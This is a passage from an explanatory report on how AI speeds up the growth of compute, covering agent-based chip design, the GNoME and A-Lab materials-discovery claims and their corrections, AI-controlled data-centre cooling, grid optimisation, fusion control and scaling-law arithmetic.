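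Gemini 3.1 Pro passed only 18.9% of the benchmark by itself, and 84.4% as part of the full system. The system added other agents and "skill packs", which are written guides with sample scripts and advice from experienced engineers. *PDAGENT-BENCH* (2026), which tested 11 general models on 353 layout tasks, also found that the models understood the concepts much better than they could use the tools. GPT-4 had the same problem with Nvidia's in-house tool. But the missing knowledge can often be written down, and a new general model can use the same guides as soon as it is released.

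Specialist software can also improve the design itself. *Can Agents Design Better Chips with a Higher Level Abstraction?* (Ding, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that wrote RTL directly with agents that used a high-level synthesis compiler, which turns ordinary program code into RTL, and then refined its output. Across 11 tasks, the circuits made with the compiler were 2.6 times faster on average. The compiler contains design knowledge that the agents would otherwise have to work out.

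People still choose the goals. In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026), a person proposed the main directions, approved the work and decided when to stop, while agents did the detailed design and testing. Verkor found that human review had become the main bottleneck.

### Language models that write placement algorithms

Language models can also rewrite the specialist tools. In *Order Matters* (2026), a language model writes code that sets the order in which a simple program places macros. The method repeatedly generates new ordering rules, much as AlphaEvolve does with other programs. AlphaChip always places the largest macros first, but a generated rule can account for how strongly each remaining macro is connected to those already placed.

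*CoEvoP&R* (2026) applies the idea to the placement objective, using a language model and feedback from routing to develop new formulas for a placer to minimise. Such formulas might guide a placer better than AlphaChip's proxy cost. A third project, *MacroAgent* (2026), has agents design algorithms that adjust a rough macro layout so that it meets the placement rules.

Yu and colleagues describe a much larger case, in which agents based on general language models rewrote ABC, a synthesis program with about a million lines of code. The agents kept only changes that passed checks for correctness and quality. The finished program is a narrow tool that engineers can run without a language model.

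The main obstacle is slow testing. An agent can test a small piece of RTL quickly, but to judge a change to a layout program it may have to place and route many whole designs, which Yu and colleagues say can take days or weeks. More compute would let the agent run more of these tests at once, which makes tool-writing a more promising fourth link in the chip loop than AlphaChip's own training.

### Do general models displace specialists or only operate them?

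General models have been overtaking specialist AI models in chip design. In 2023 the specialist model ChipNeMo beat GPT-4, but by 2026 GPT-5.3 could solve all of Nvidia's RTL-writing problems without a specialist model. Even the successful specialist models now start from general coding models or learn from a general model's answers. This suggests that the best AI chip designer will also be capable in other fields.

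One can argue that general models merely operate chip-design tools, because conventional software produces the layout. An agent that runs Cadence's placer will get much the same layout as an engineer would, unless it finds better settings. A better language model could not make up for a company's lack of good placement, routing and timing software, at least until language models can write such software themselves.

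But almost every chipmaker can buy that software, so it gives none of them a lasting lead. The choice of general model makes a bigger difference. On DVBench, five models used the same agent program (Claude Code) and the same simulator, but success rates ranged from 4% for GLM 5.3 to 19% for GPT-6 Astra. When Qian and colleagues kept GPT-6 Astra and changed the agent program, the rate stayed between 18% and 21%.

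General models also have more to gain from extra compute than a placement tool that finishes in 20 minutes. So although chip design still needs the conventional tools, the part of it that compounds into further capability is probably shifting to general models.

### Rules that permit only narrow AI

If general models displace specialist chip-design tools, a rule that allowed only narrow AI would also ban the best AI for designing chips. Supporters of the rule might welcome that, since it would slow the cycle in which AI designs better chips and those chips are used to build better AI. But the ban would also give companies and governments a stronger reason to cheat, because a secret general model would help them design better chips in addition to its other uses.

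Enforcement would also be difficult, because a model sold for one purpose can keep its other skills. ChipNeMo did only slightly worse on general academic tests after its extra training on chip design. A regulator that approved such a model as a "chip-design tool" would in fact be approving a general model. To enforce the rule, it would have to test what the model can do outside chip design.

If specialist tools still matter most in chip design, the same rule would affect chipmakers much less, because they could keep their placers, routers and timing software. It would also do less to slow the growth of compute, since the industry improved its chips for decades with such tools and without language models. Slowing that growth further would require a separate limit, such as Aguirre's cap on compute or the draft treaty's restrictions on designing AI chips.

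The current mix of general and specialist tools leaves another loophole. Before a ban took effect, a company could have general models rewrite its synthesis and placement software, or train a small specialist model as the *RTL-Interact* team did. The rewritten software would pass any test of whether a tool is narrow, and the small model might too. A rule could cover tools that general models helped to make, but by now that would include a large share of ordinary software.

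## AI materials discovery: GNoME and the A-Lab

AI systems that design chips, like human designers, are limited to materials that factories can already use. A better material could improve every chip that contains it, so AI that finds materials might also help AI advance. In November 2023, *Nature* published papers on two such systems. Google DeepMind built GNoME (graph networks for materials exploration) to predict new crystals, while the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, tries to make predicted compounds.

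### How GNoME tests a crystal

Chemists can write down far more combinations of elements than they could ever test, and most would never form a stable crystal. Merchant, Batzner and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, describe how GNoME searches for the ones that would:

1. Software takes known crystals and swaps some of their atoms for other elements. Over the whole project, this produced more than a billion candidates.
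2. A graph neural network predicts each candidate's energy. Each node is an atom, and an edge joins any two atoms less than 0.4 nanometres apart.
3. The team recalculates the energy of the most promising candidates with density functional theory (DFT), a standard approximation to the quantum mechanics of electrons. DFT is much slower than the network.
4. Software compares the result with the energies of known compounds that contain the same elements.
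5. The DFT results become training data for the next network, and the stable crystals become starting points for more swaps.

A second version of the search starts from a chemical formula alone and tries 100 random arrangements of the atoms.

The comparison in step 4 matters because a crystal can break up into other compounds whose total energy is lower. For example, two elements, A and B, might have an energy of 0, and a known compound AB an energy of −1 unit per atom. In a proposed compound A₃B, half of the atoms could form AB while the other half stayed as pure A, for an average of −0.5 per atom. A₃B would therefore be stable at −0.6 but not at −0.4. Chemists call the lowest energy available at each ratio of A to B the convex hull, and a stable compound lies on it.

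Each discovery can lower the hull for other compounds. Suppose GNoME also proposes A₂B at −0.70. This is lower than the −0.67 average for a mixture of AB and pure A, so A₂B is stable. But if A₃B exists at −0.6, A₂B can break up into A₃B and AB, which average −0.73, so A₂B is no longer stable.

GNoME has two totals because a structure's stability depends on which compounds it is compared with. About 2.2 million of its structures were stable compared with previously known compounds, but only about 381,000 remained stable once the team also compared them with one another. Before GNoME, researchers knew of about 48,000 stable crystals.

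### Each round trains the next network

The hit rate is the share of the network's picks that DFT confirms as stable. It rose steadily over six rounds of training.

| Search | Hit rate at the start | Hit rate at the end |
|---|---|---|
| From a full crystal structure | Under 6% | Over 80% |
| From a chemical formula alone | Under 3% | About 33% |

Earlier searches had reached about 1%. The network's average error in energy also roughly halved, and Merchant and colleagues found that it kept falling in a regular way as the training data grew. They point out that researchers can always calculate more materials data, whereas new text for language models is harder to generate.

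This feedback loop runs entirely on computers, and it was strong, since the first hit rate in the table rose more than 13-fold. That rate is now 80%, so it can rise by at most another quarter. The energies are also useful for little besides predicting how atoms behave.

More rounds can't correct errors in DFT itself. The calculations assume a perfectly ordered crystal at absolute zero, and so will a network trained on them. AlphaChip's proxy cost created a similar problem.

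### How many of the crystals are new materials?

Merchant and colleagues described their results as an "order-of-magnitude expansion in stable materials known to humanity". In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (2024), the experimental chemists Cheetham and Seshadri checked the first 250 entries in a public archive of about 2,000 GNoME crystals and ten random entries from the full list. They found little evidence of compounds that were at once credible, new and useful.

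Their objection about usefulness depends partly on definition. They call a compound a material only once it has shown some useful property, and GNoME had predicted only stability. But some entries could hardly be useful under any definition. More than 18,000 contain promethium, actinium or protactinium, which are radioactive and available only in tiny amounts. Another 23,529 contain other highly radioactive elements, such as plutonium. Together these make up about 11% of the list.

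The more serious objection is that many of GNoME's crystals may not be new. One contains terbium, samarium, selenium and oxygen. Terbium and samarium ions have the same charge and nearly the same size, so in a real crystal they would almost certainly occupy the same positions at random. DFT puts them in separate positions because it leaves out entropy, which favours random arrangements at the high temperatures where chemists make such compounds. The predicted crystal is therefore probably a disordered version of a known structure. Cheetham and Seshadri found known structural counterparts for all ten GNoME entries they picked at random.

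They still thought the approach was sound, since the overall compositions were believable. They also noted that most breakthroughs in materials come from exploring known compounds. A longer list of believable compounds could therefore help, if someone removed the trivial variations.

In 404 Media's *Is Google's AI Actually Discovering 'Millions of New Materials?'*, Google DeepMind said it stood by all its claims. It said that using known structures with different elements was a deliberate part of the method, and that other scientists had independently made hundreds of the predicted crystals. Merchant and colleagues had counted 736 of these. That is 0.2% of the 381,000, but it doesn't show how often the predictions succeed, because nobody has tried to make most of the others. GNoME also didn't cause those 736 discoveries, since the chemists were working independently of it.

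According to a 2025 *Nature* feature, Ekin Dogus Cubuk, a lead author who has since left to found the start-up Periodic Labs, later accepted that many of the ordered crystals would probably turn out to be disordered. He described GNoME as a guide to compounds worth investigating. Johannes Margraf of the University of Bayreuth and his colleagues had estimated the share that would be disordered at 80–84%, using a model trained on measured crystals.

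If that estimate is right, 60,000 to 76,000 of the crystals would have ordered structures, as predicted. That could still exceed the 48,000 stable crystals known before, though it would include some of the radioactive ones and some trivial variations. GNoME may therefore have been an advance in prediction, even though "materials known to humanity" was an overstatement.

Two years after the paper's publication, the chemistry magazine C&EN reported calls to retract it from critics who said that many of its crystals were duplicates. The problem isn't unique to AI, since C&EN also described near-duplicates in databases of measured crystals, according to a newsletter article from the International Union of Crystallography.

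### What the A-Lab's robots do

In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) wanted to close the gap between predicting compounds and making them. They chose 57 targets from the Materials Project, a public database of calculated crystals, and cross-checked them against DeepMind's data. Each target had to be stable in air and need only readily available ingredients, so the targets were not a random sample of GNoME's list.

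For each target, the A-Lab worked through these steps:

1. Software trained on about 33,000 published procedures suggested up to five sets of ingredients, based on similar compounds, and a furnace temperature.
2. Robots weighed and mixed the powders, heated them for four hours and ground up the product.
3. A machine measured how the product scattered X-rays, which depends on how its atoms are arranged.
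4. A neural network compared the pattern with simulated ones to work out which compounds were present.
5. If the target made up half of the product or less, another program chose new ingredients to avoid reactions that had led nowhere.

The A-Lab tried 353 recipes in 17 days. By the team's corrected count, it made 36 of the 57 targets, failed to make 17 and produced unclear results for four. The last step improved the yield of nine targets, including six that the first recipes had failed to make at all.

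Like GNoME, the A-Lab learned from its own results. It recorded 88 reactions between pairs of compounds and used them to predict how some untested recipes would turn out, which could cut the number of recipes left to try by as much as 80%. These records came from real powders, unlike GNoME's training data. The failures also revealed mistakes in the calculations, which probably made at least two targets look stable when they were not.

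The A-Lab made 36 compounds in 17 days, which is fast for a laboratory, but at that rate it would need almost 500 years to make all of the 381,000 compounds from GNoME. More laboratories would help, but choosing the targets better would make more sense.

### The correction

The original paper reported 41 new materials from 58 targets, and 43 once people had helped with two more. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, went through all 43 and concluded that none was new. They found at least one problem in 35 of the 36 products that the team had counted as full successes. (These are not the same 36 as in the corrected count.)

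- **No evidence of order (24 products).** The A-Lab had probably made a known, disordered compound instead of the ordered one it was aiming for.
- **Poor fit (18 products).** The X-ray pattern expected from the reported structure did not match the measurements, and often lacked strong peaks.
- **A different structure (8 products).** The team had fitted the measurements to a structure other than the one predicted.
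- **Already known (3 products).** The A-Lab had made the right compound, but other chemists had reported it before.

Five of the disordered compounds are related to Naples yellow, a pigment the ancient Egyptians used.

Gerbrand Ceder, who co-led the A-Lab work, replied in *Nature* that the laboratory had made the compounds his team reported, without instructions for making them. He said chemists usually count a disordered version of a predicted compound as a success. In their *Author Correction*, Szymanski and colleagues conceded that the compounds were new to the A-Lab's software but "not necessarily new to science". They removed one target that had been in the training data by mistake, re-analysed the X-ray patterns by hand, and confirmed 36 of the remaining 40 successes. Outside reviewers checked the new analysis.

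The critics were right about novelty, which was why the paper attracted so much attention. The corrected result is still useful, because a laboratory that can make an unfamiliar compound without a recipe could save chemists a lot of work. But the dispute over disorder also affects how the compounds can be used, because a disordered crystal may conduct electricity or heat quite differently from the predicted ordered one, and a chipmaker would choose it for those properties.

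A review of robotic laboratories, *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery*, still repeats the A-Lab's original count of 41 new compounds from 58 targets.

### Materials made to order

Newer systems look for materials with a particular property instead of listing everything that might be stable. Microsoft's MatterGen works a little like an image generator. A researcher specifies a property, and the model proposes crystals that should have it. In one test, Microsoft's team asked for a crystal with a resistance to compression of 200 gigapascals. A partner laboratory made one of the proposed crystals and measured 169. A crystallographer later argued that the crystal was a disordered compound chemists had known since 1972, and that it had been in MatterGen's training data.

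Researchers at MIT have added design rules to this kind of model so that it proposes lattices associated with unusual quantum properties. They generated millions of candidates and made two of them, according to MIT's *New tool makes generative AI models more likely to create breakthrough materials* (2025). Mingda Li, one of the researchers, said the field needs "one really good material" rather than ten million new ones.

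Making the predicted materials is still the slow step. *From prediction to realization*, a review of AI for inorganic materials, contrasts the millions of structures AI has predicted to be stable with the several hundred that chemists had made. Superconductor research may be developing the same gap. In July 2026 an AI agent called ElementsClaw screened 2.4 million crystals and predicted 68,000 candidate superconductors, according to 詹媛 (2026), in *AI“找”新材料，会取代科学家吗*.

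Some automated laboratories measure how well a device works, which is a more useful test than whether a compound exists. One German system can make and test about 216 thin-film devices in a working day. Another adjusted ten settings for making solar cells and reached efficiencies above 23%. *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026) describes laboratories that run around the clock on problems from batteries to cancer treatment.

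It is hard to say how much AI has sped up materials research overall. A widely discussed economics paper, *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024), reported that scientists at a large company discovered 44% more materials when they used AI. In May 2025 MIT, where the paper's author had been a student, announced that it had no confidence in the data or the findings.

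Konstantin Novoselov, who shared the 2010 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on graphene, said recently that he had seen no major breakthrough from AI in materials discovery despite five or six years of activity. A more optimistic professor at Northwestern University, also quoted by 詹媛, said that developing an alloy used to take perhaps 20 years and might now take six months to three years.

### Which materials a chip needs

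Chipmakers have specific problems that a new material could solve.

| Material | Job | Problem | Usual form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interconnects | Wires between transistors | Copper resists current more as wires get thinner | Metal |
| Insulators | Keep wires and parts of transistors separate | Thin layers leak current, and many trap heat | Mostly glassy films |
| Photoresists | Light-sensitive coatings used to print the circuit | Finer patterns need sharper reactions to less light | Mostly polymers, some metal compounds |

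GNoME covers only inorganic crystals, so its list leaves out polymers and glasses, as Cheetham and Seshadri point out. This excludes most photoresists and many insulators. The list could include new conductors for interconnects, but a compound's stability alone doesn't show whether it conducts well in a wire a few nanometres wide.

The start-up Discovered Materials is looking for electrical insulators that conduct heat. Much of the energy an AI chip uses goes into moving data between memory and processor. Stacking the two would shorten the distance, but today's insulators trap too much heat in the stack. Discovered Materials' *Material Discovery Bench* estimates that stacking could use 10 to 100 times less energy per bit, though the company has an interest in a high estimate.

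It also tested seven language models on the problem. They found between 1.3 and 4 candidates per run that passed its computer checks, but only one candidate across all seven models had a plausible manufacturing method. The company is trying to make the candidates in its own laboratory.

### How long a factory takes to adopt one

Zhang Zengzhi of the Chinese Materials Research Society told 詹媛 that a new material usually takes 10 to 20 years to get from the laboratory into use. The United States launched a programme in 2011 to cut that time by more than half, and China set a similar goal. More than a decade later, the shorter times and lower costs they aimed for are not common anywhere.

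Chip factories need materials that meet much stricter standards than the A-Lab's. The A-Lab makes powders and counts a powder as a success if more than half of it is the target compound. A chip factory needs an extremely pure film, often only a few atoms thick, that covers a whole wafer evenly and survives hundreds of later steps. In 2007 Intel began selling processors with a hafnium-based insulator, after the industry had spent about a decade looking for a replacement for silicon dioxide. Chemists had known about hafnium oxide for much longer, and the difficulty was in making it work inside a transistor, so a system like GNoME could have added little to that effort.

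There is no well-documented case of a production chip that contains a material AI discovered. This doesn't show that the approach has failed, because new materials usually take 10 to 20 years to reach factories. On that timeline, a GNoME crystal from 2023 would reach them between 2033 and 2043.

AI may help chipmakers sooner by improving how they make known materials than by discovering new ones. Haozhe Wang's group at Duke University wanted to grow a two-dimensional semiconductor, a sheet so thin that it might one day replace silicon in the smallest transistors. Wang's students expected months of trial and error. The group gave a language model the published research and details of its equipment, and the settings it produced worked the first time, as 孙滔 (2026) reports in *一个材料科学家，敢把实验室交给AI*. Growing a sheet once is much easier than growing it reliably in a factory, but this kind of help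 applies to working out how to make a material, the stage that takes most of the time.

### A fast loop inside a slow one

Materials discovery involves two feedback loops. In the inner loop, GNoME's predictions are tested with DFT calculations, and the results are used to train a better GNoME. In the outer loop, which is the only one that adds compute, a predicted crystal has to become a compound, then a film, then part of a chip, and the chip's extra compute has to improve the next materials model.

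The team completed six rounds of the inner loop in under three years, but one round of the outer loop could take 10 to 20 years. A new material that took 15 years to arrive and made chips 10% better would improve them by an average of 0.6% a year, compared with 4.9% for a design tool that delivers the same gain every two years. A material that made chips ten times better over the same 15 years would average 17% a year. Epoch AI estimates that the world's compute already grows tenfold in about two years.

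The last of the four links in the chip loop is the strongest for GNoME, the reverse of AlphaChip's position. GNoME could use far more compute to train larger networks and run more DFT calculations, but none of the crystals it predicted have been used in chips.

New materials could matter more once other improvements run out. Davidson and colleagues think the current kind of chip has roughly a 200-fold gain in efficiency left, and better layouts and circuits can't take it past that limit. Going further would probably require new materials, which take so long to adopt that the search would have to start many years before chipmakers needed them.

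## Energy savings: data-centre cooling and power grids

Saving electricity can increase compute much sooner than a new material can. If a data centre is short of power, every kilowatt its operator saves on cooling can run more chips. But the savings are limited to the power that cooling uses, which is already very little in the best data centres.

The usual measure of this is power usage effectiveness (PUE):

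PUE = total power used by the data centre / power used by its computers

At a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1, all of a data centre's electricity would go to the computers. Anything above 1 is overhead, mostly cooling and losses in electrical equipment. With a fixed electricity supply, removing all the overhead would increase computing by a fraction equal to PUE − 1. Google's *Growing the internet while reducing energy consumption* gives a PUE of 1.09 for the company's data centres, so Google could do at most 9% more computing this way. A data centre at the industry average of 1.56 could do up to 56% more.

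### DeepMind's control of Google's cooling

A cooling plant is hard to tune by hand because its pumps, chillers and cooling towers affect one another and the weather keeps changing. Evans and Gao (2016), in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%*, describe neural networks trained on past readings from thousands of sensors. One group of networks predicted the power usage effectiveness (PUE) that different settings would produce. Two more groups predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, so the system could reject unsafe settings. Staff carried out the system's recommendations.

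Google tested the system in one working data centre by turning its recommendations on and later off. The PUE fell sharply when they were turned on and jumped back when they were turned off. The weather is unlikely to have changed at exactly those two moments, so this is good evidence that the system caused the drop. But Evans and Gao show data from only one "typical day", and they describe the saving both as "up to" 40% and as a consistent 40%.

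That figure covers only the energy used for cooling. The data centre's whole overhead fell by 15%, which implies that cooling made up 0.15/0.40, or about 38%, of the overhead. Evans and Gao don't state the site's PUE. If it was 1.12, Google's average at the time, the overhead fell from 12% of the computers' power to 10.2%, and the gain in computing on the same supply was

1.12 / 1.102 = 1.016

or 1.6%. That is close to the 1.7% estimated for AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule and faster kernel together.

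Operators found that carrying out the recommendations took too much work, so DeepMind later let the system control the cooling directly. DeepMind's *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* describes how, every five minutes, the system reads the sensors, predicts the effect of many possible actions, and discards any whose predicted effect is too uncertain or that break a safety rule. The data centre's own control system checks the chosen action again before applying it, and operators can take back control at any time.

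Within months the automatic system was saving about 30% on average. DeepMind had limited it to a narrower range of settings than the earlier system, which may explain why it saved less than 40%. According to BestHub's *How DeepMind’s AI Cuts Data‑Center Cooling Costs by 40%*, the saving in power used per unit of heat removed grew from 12% to about 30% over nine months. DeepMind attributes the growth to more data, but the seasons may also have contributed, since this measure doesn't correct for outdoor temperature and one operator said the AI had learned to take advantage of winter conditions.

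### Newer trials

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports a later, fairer comparison by DeepMind and Google at two commercial facilities, a university campus and a complex with shops, flats and a clinic. The AI and the existing controller ran on alternate days, so that both faced similar weather. The AI used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. These savings are much smaller than those Google reported for its data centres, but they don't show that the earlier figures were wrong, because cooling demand changes more in such buildings than in a data centre.

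In 2024 a team led from Tsinghua University ran an AI controller for more than 2,000 hours in a commercial data centre in China. *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu et al., 2025) reports that the controller cut the energy used by the server rooms' air-cooling units by 14–21%. Comparisons between days in the same week showed savings of 14–18%, while the 21% figure compares a day in November with two days in May.

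Those units used little energy to begin with. In one room, their consumption fell from 4.4% of the servers' energy to 3.4%, so the saving could power only about 1% more servers. The saving also excludes any change in the energy used by the chillers and cooling towers that supply the cold water. The AI tended to slow the fans and open the water valves slightly wider, which may have increased the chillers' load slightly.

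The company FLUIX AI (2026) says its system took control of the cooling at a data centre in Knoxville, Tennessee, and improved power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of the site's total energy use to that of its computing equipment, by 6.6%. If the ratio itself fell by that much, the site could run about 7% more computers on the same supply. But the reported energy saving of 0.4 megawatt-hours a day is a modelled estimate, and it averages only 17 kilowatts. The company also projects up to 130 kilowatts of spare power across the whole site.

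Most research on the subject is never tested in a working data centre. Ullah, Begum and Ullah (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers*, classified 28 studies of control methods, mostly from their abstracts, and found that 18 had used only simulation while five had used physical hardware or a production site. Simulation is safer because a controller that learns by trial and error could overheat servers. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) cites this risk as a reason Meta trained its controller in a simulator. The results are hard to compare, and Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that reported savings may be of little use in predicting what another operator would save.

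### A gain that runs out

The table shows how the value of better cooling depends on the starting point. The third column is calculated assuming the same 15% cut in overhead that Google reported in 2016.

| Data centre | PUE | Extra computing from a 15% cut in overhead | Extra computing with no overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry average | 1.56 | 5.7% | 56% |
| Google average, 2016 | 1.12 | 1.6% | 12% |
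| Google average, 2026 | 1.09 | 1.3% | 9% |
| Frontier supercomputer | 1.05 | 0.7% | 5% |
| Google's Lancaster, Ohio, site | 1.04 | 0.6% | 4% |

Repeating the cut saves less each time. Starting from a PUE of 1.12, the first 15% cut in overhead removes 0.018, the next 0.0153 and the one after that 0.013. The total reduction can never exceed the initial overhead of 0.12.

The overhead has shrunk slowly across Google's data centres. The company's average stayed at 1.12 for about five years, reached 1.11 at the end of 2017 and 1.10 at the end of 2019, and is now 1.09. If every Google site had matched the 2016 test, the average would have dropped to about 1.10 immediately. The slower fall may mean that Google deployed the AI gradually or that it saved less at other sites. All the improvements since 2016, including those from AI, allow only 2.8% more computing on the same supply of electricity.

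Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, is already efficient enough that better cooling control could save little of its total energy. In *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center*, Jadhav and Liu (2026) simulated its cooling with a year of real data and found that better pump speeds and water temperatures could save 27.8% of the cooling energy. They used conventional optimisation rather than a learned controller. This saving is 505 megawatt-hours a year, or about 0.5% of what the computer uses at its average load of 12 megawatts.

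An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026), found only 85 megawatt-hours of waste in the same year. It compared the plant with a model of its own usual behaviour, so it would have missed waste that was always there.

Better hardware can remove overhead without AI. NVIDIA's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub* says that its newest systems can be cooled with liquid as warm as 45°C, which in many climates can release its heat outdoors without a chiller. A data centre that doesn't need a chiller gains nothing from a controller that saves 40% of a chiller's energy.

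More compute wouldn't do much for the controller either, so the fourth link of the chip loop is almost missing here. Luo and colleagues retrained their controller every day, but a month of operation produced only about 10,000 training examples, very few by modern AI standards. By the definition used for code-breaking, better cooling is a one-off advantage, although its owner keeps the extra compute for as long as the data centre runs.

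### What a saved megawatt is worth

Where electricity is plentiful, saving a megawatt only lowers the bill, by about $700,000 a year at an assumed price of $80 per megawatt-hour. Where the power supply limits how many chips a data centre can run, the saved megawatt could run about 800 more Jalapeño chips, at the earlier estimate of 1.25 kilowatts each, and the owner gains their output.

Many AI companies are now limited by how much power they can get. SemiAnalysis, which found power to be OpenAI's main limit, says that connecting to the grid has repeatedly taken longer than building the data centre and getting the hardware. Some operators therefore generate electricity on site, often with gas turbines. xAI's Colossus 2 data centre relies heavily on such generators because its grid connection is far behind.

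On-site power also limits the value of a saved megawatt, because an operator who can get a turbine quickly has no reason to spend more on better cooling than the turbine would cost.

Data centres' demand for electricity is growing much faster than cooling can improve. Google's data centres used 42 terawatt-hours in 2025, 38.4% more than the year before, according to S&P Global (2026). At that rate, their consumption grows by 9% in just over three months. Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026) reports that the data centres are becoming more efficient, but the AI infrastructure is growing faster. Jadhav and Liu cite an International Energy Agency projection that data centres worldwide will use more than 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, up from 415 in 2024.

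The maximum possible saving is still large in absolute terms. At a PUE of 1.09, about 400 megawatts of Google's average consumption of 4.8 gigawatts is overhead. That could power some 320,000 Jalapeño chips, though no operator could recover all of it.

To make room for more chips, a saving also has to come when the site's power demand peaks, usually on the hottest days, because a grid connection limits how much power the site can draw at once. Savings in winter lower the bill but don't let the operator install more hardware. In the Frontier simulation, savings were largest in summer, reaching 33% of cooling energy in July, so some of them might allow extra capacity.

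Ullah and colleagues point out that studies of cooling usually assume fixed demand for computing. In their formula, if efficiency lowers the cost of computing by a fraction δ, demand rises by a fraction εδ, where ε measures how strongly buyers respond to price. With δ = 1.6% and ε = 1, demand grows by 1.6% and uses up almost all the electricity saved. The efficiency gain then does little to cut emissions, but the extra computing is its whole benefit for AI development.

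### Power grids

AI could also increase the supply of electricity, which is much further from its limit. Davidson and colleagues estimated that solar power could grow 3,000-fold.

The software that runs power grids is one candidate for energy savings. Grid operators have to decide how much each power station should generate so that supply meets demand at the lowest cost, without overloading a line or letting voltages drift too far. Engineers call this the AC optimal power flow problem. Exact methods are slow on large grids, so Google trained a neural network to estimate the answer. If the estimate breaks one of the grid's limits, slower software has to correct it.

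According to Google DeepMind's May 2026 update, AlphaEvolve raised the share of estimates that stayed within all the limits from 14% to over 88%, leaving less than 12% in need of repair. This score also has a ceiling, at 100%, but it doesn't limit the supply of electricity. Faster calculations might let operators update their plans more often and use existing lines closer to their safe capacity.

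This work has not been shown to deliver any usable electricity. The update doesn't name a grid that uses the network or estimate how much more power a grid could carry. Running a grid according to an estimate can also be expensive, even if the estimate meets every limit.

Faster grid connection would help AI companies more directly. Before a new power station or data centre can connect, engineers run many power-flow calculations to check whether it would overload the network. In 2025 PJM, the largest US grid operator, announced that it would work with Google and Tapestry, a project of Google's parent company, on AI tools for handling connection requests. There seems to be no published measurement of how much electricity has reached customers sooner as a result. Even if the calculations were instant, lines, transformers and power stations would still take time to build, so Amdahl's law limits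 the overall speedup here as it does in chip design.

Data centres might also connect sooner if they agreed to use less power when the grid is under strain. Ullah and colleagues describe research on delaying computing jobs that aren't urgent, and Google already shifts some of its work to hours with cleaner electricity. This flexibility uses existing power stations and lines more fully, but the amount of work that can wait limits the gain. Large training runs can also threaten grid equipment, because thousands of chips starting and stopping together make power demand swing rapidly.

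### Fusion

Fusion has the most potential of these cases but is the furthest from delivering power. A tokamak, the most common type of experimental fusion reactor, uses magnets to hold a plasma, which is a gas so hot that its atoms have broken apart. The plasma is unstable, so the magnets have to correct its shape and position thousands of times a second.

In 2022 DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center reported in *Nature* that a neural network trained in simulation had controlled all 19 magnetic coils of a real tokamak. It held the plasma in several shapes and also maintained two separate plasmas at once. The experiments lasted only seconds, and the reactor was never meant to generate electricity.

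No fusion reactor has yet supplied electricity to a grid. Besides controlling its plasma, a fusion power station would need to produce far more energy than it consumes, make its own fuel and use materials that survive years of radiation. AI may shorten the work on plasma control, but the rest would still take years.

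## How extra computing power turns into general capability

Better chip layouts, faster kernels and more efficient cooling all help AI by providing more compute. That compute can be used for any purpose, even when the tool behind the gain is very narrow. AlphaChip can only place components, but a TPU that uses its layouts can train a language model, predict protein structures or recommend videos.

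Chip placement tools gain little from extra compute, but developers of general models use all they can get. The feedback loop between AI and chip design therefore runs mainly through general models, and its strength depends on how much these models improve with a little more compute.

### What 10% more compute does to a language model

A language model learns by predicting the next token. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so a better model has a lower loss. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that the loss L falls steadily as the training compute C grows:

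L = (a / C)^0.05

where a is a constant. With 10% more compute, the new loss is 1.1^(−0.05), or 0.995, times the old one, a fall of about 0.5%. If the loss was 2, the typical probability that the model gives to the right token rises from 13.5% to 13.7%. Doubling the compute lowers the loss by 3.4%, and halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute.

Later work mostly supports the exponent of 0.05. Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues (2026), in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, surveyed ten earlier papers and found that nearly all give about 0.05 for a simple formula like this one. Hoffmann and colleagues' 2022 scaling law, Chinchilla, has an exponent of 0.154, but it applies only to the part of the loss above 1.69, a floor no model can get below because text is partly unpredictable. By that formula, 10% more compute cuts a total loss of 2.5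 by about 0.5%, but one of 2.0 by only about 0.2%.

The effect may also be smaller for large models. In Ferbach and colleagues' experiments, the exponent dropped to about 0.03 at the larger scales, which would make the gain 0.3%. The estimate also depends heavily on the choice of formula. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that leaving out the floor can make an exponent look less than half its true size. *Skaling* (2026), from researchers at Meta, finds that standard formulas are inaccurate for models trained on very little data, or on far more than is usual for their size. The 0.5% figure is therefore rough, and the true gain for a frontier model could be half as large.

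Better software can easily produce a larger gain than this. Ferbach and colleagues also tested a new training algorithm, and the standard one needed up to 1.4 times as much compute to reach the same loss. The largest saving is equivalent to using a 40% better chip, and anyone can download the code. Their largest model had only 2.6 billion parameters, so the saving may not hold for frontier models.

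### How many days a 10% gain is worth

If training compute grows fourfold a year, the usual trend delivers 10% more in

365 × ln(1.1) / ln(4) = 25 days

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, puts the growth since 2020 at fivefold a year, which shortens this to 22 days. Its range of fourfold to sixfold gives 25 to 19 days. The same calculation gives very different answers for other trends.

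| What is growing | Growth per year | Time to grow by 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used to train frontier language models | 5-fold | 22 days |
| Total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5-fold | 38 days |
| Computing power per dollar spent on AI chips | 1.49-fold | 87 days |

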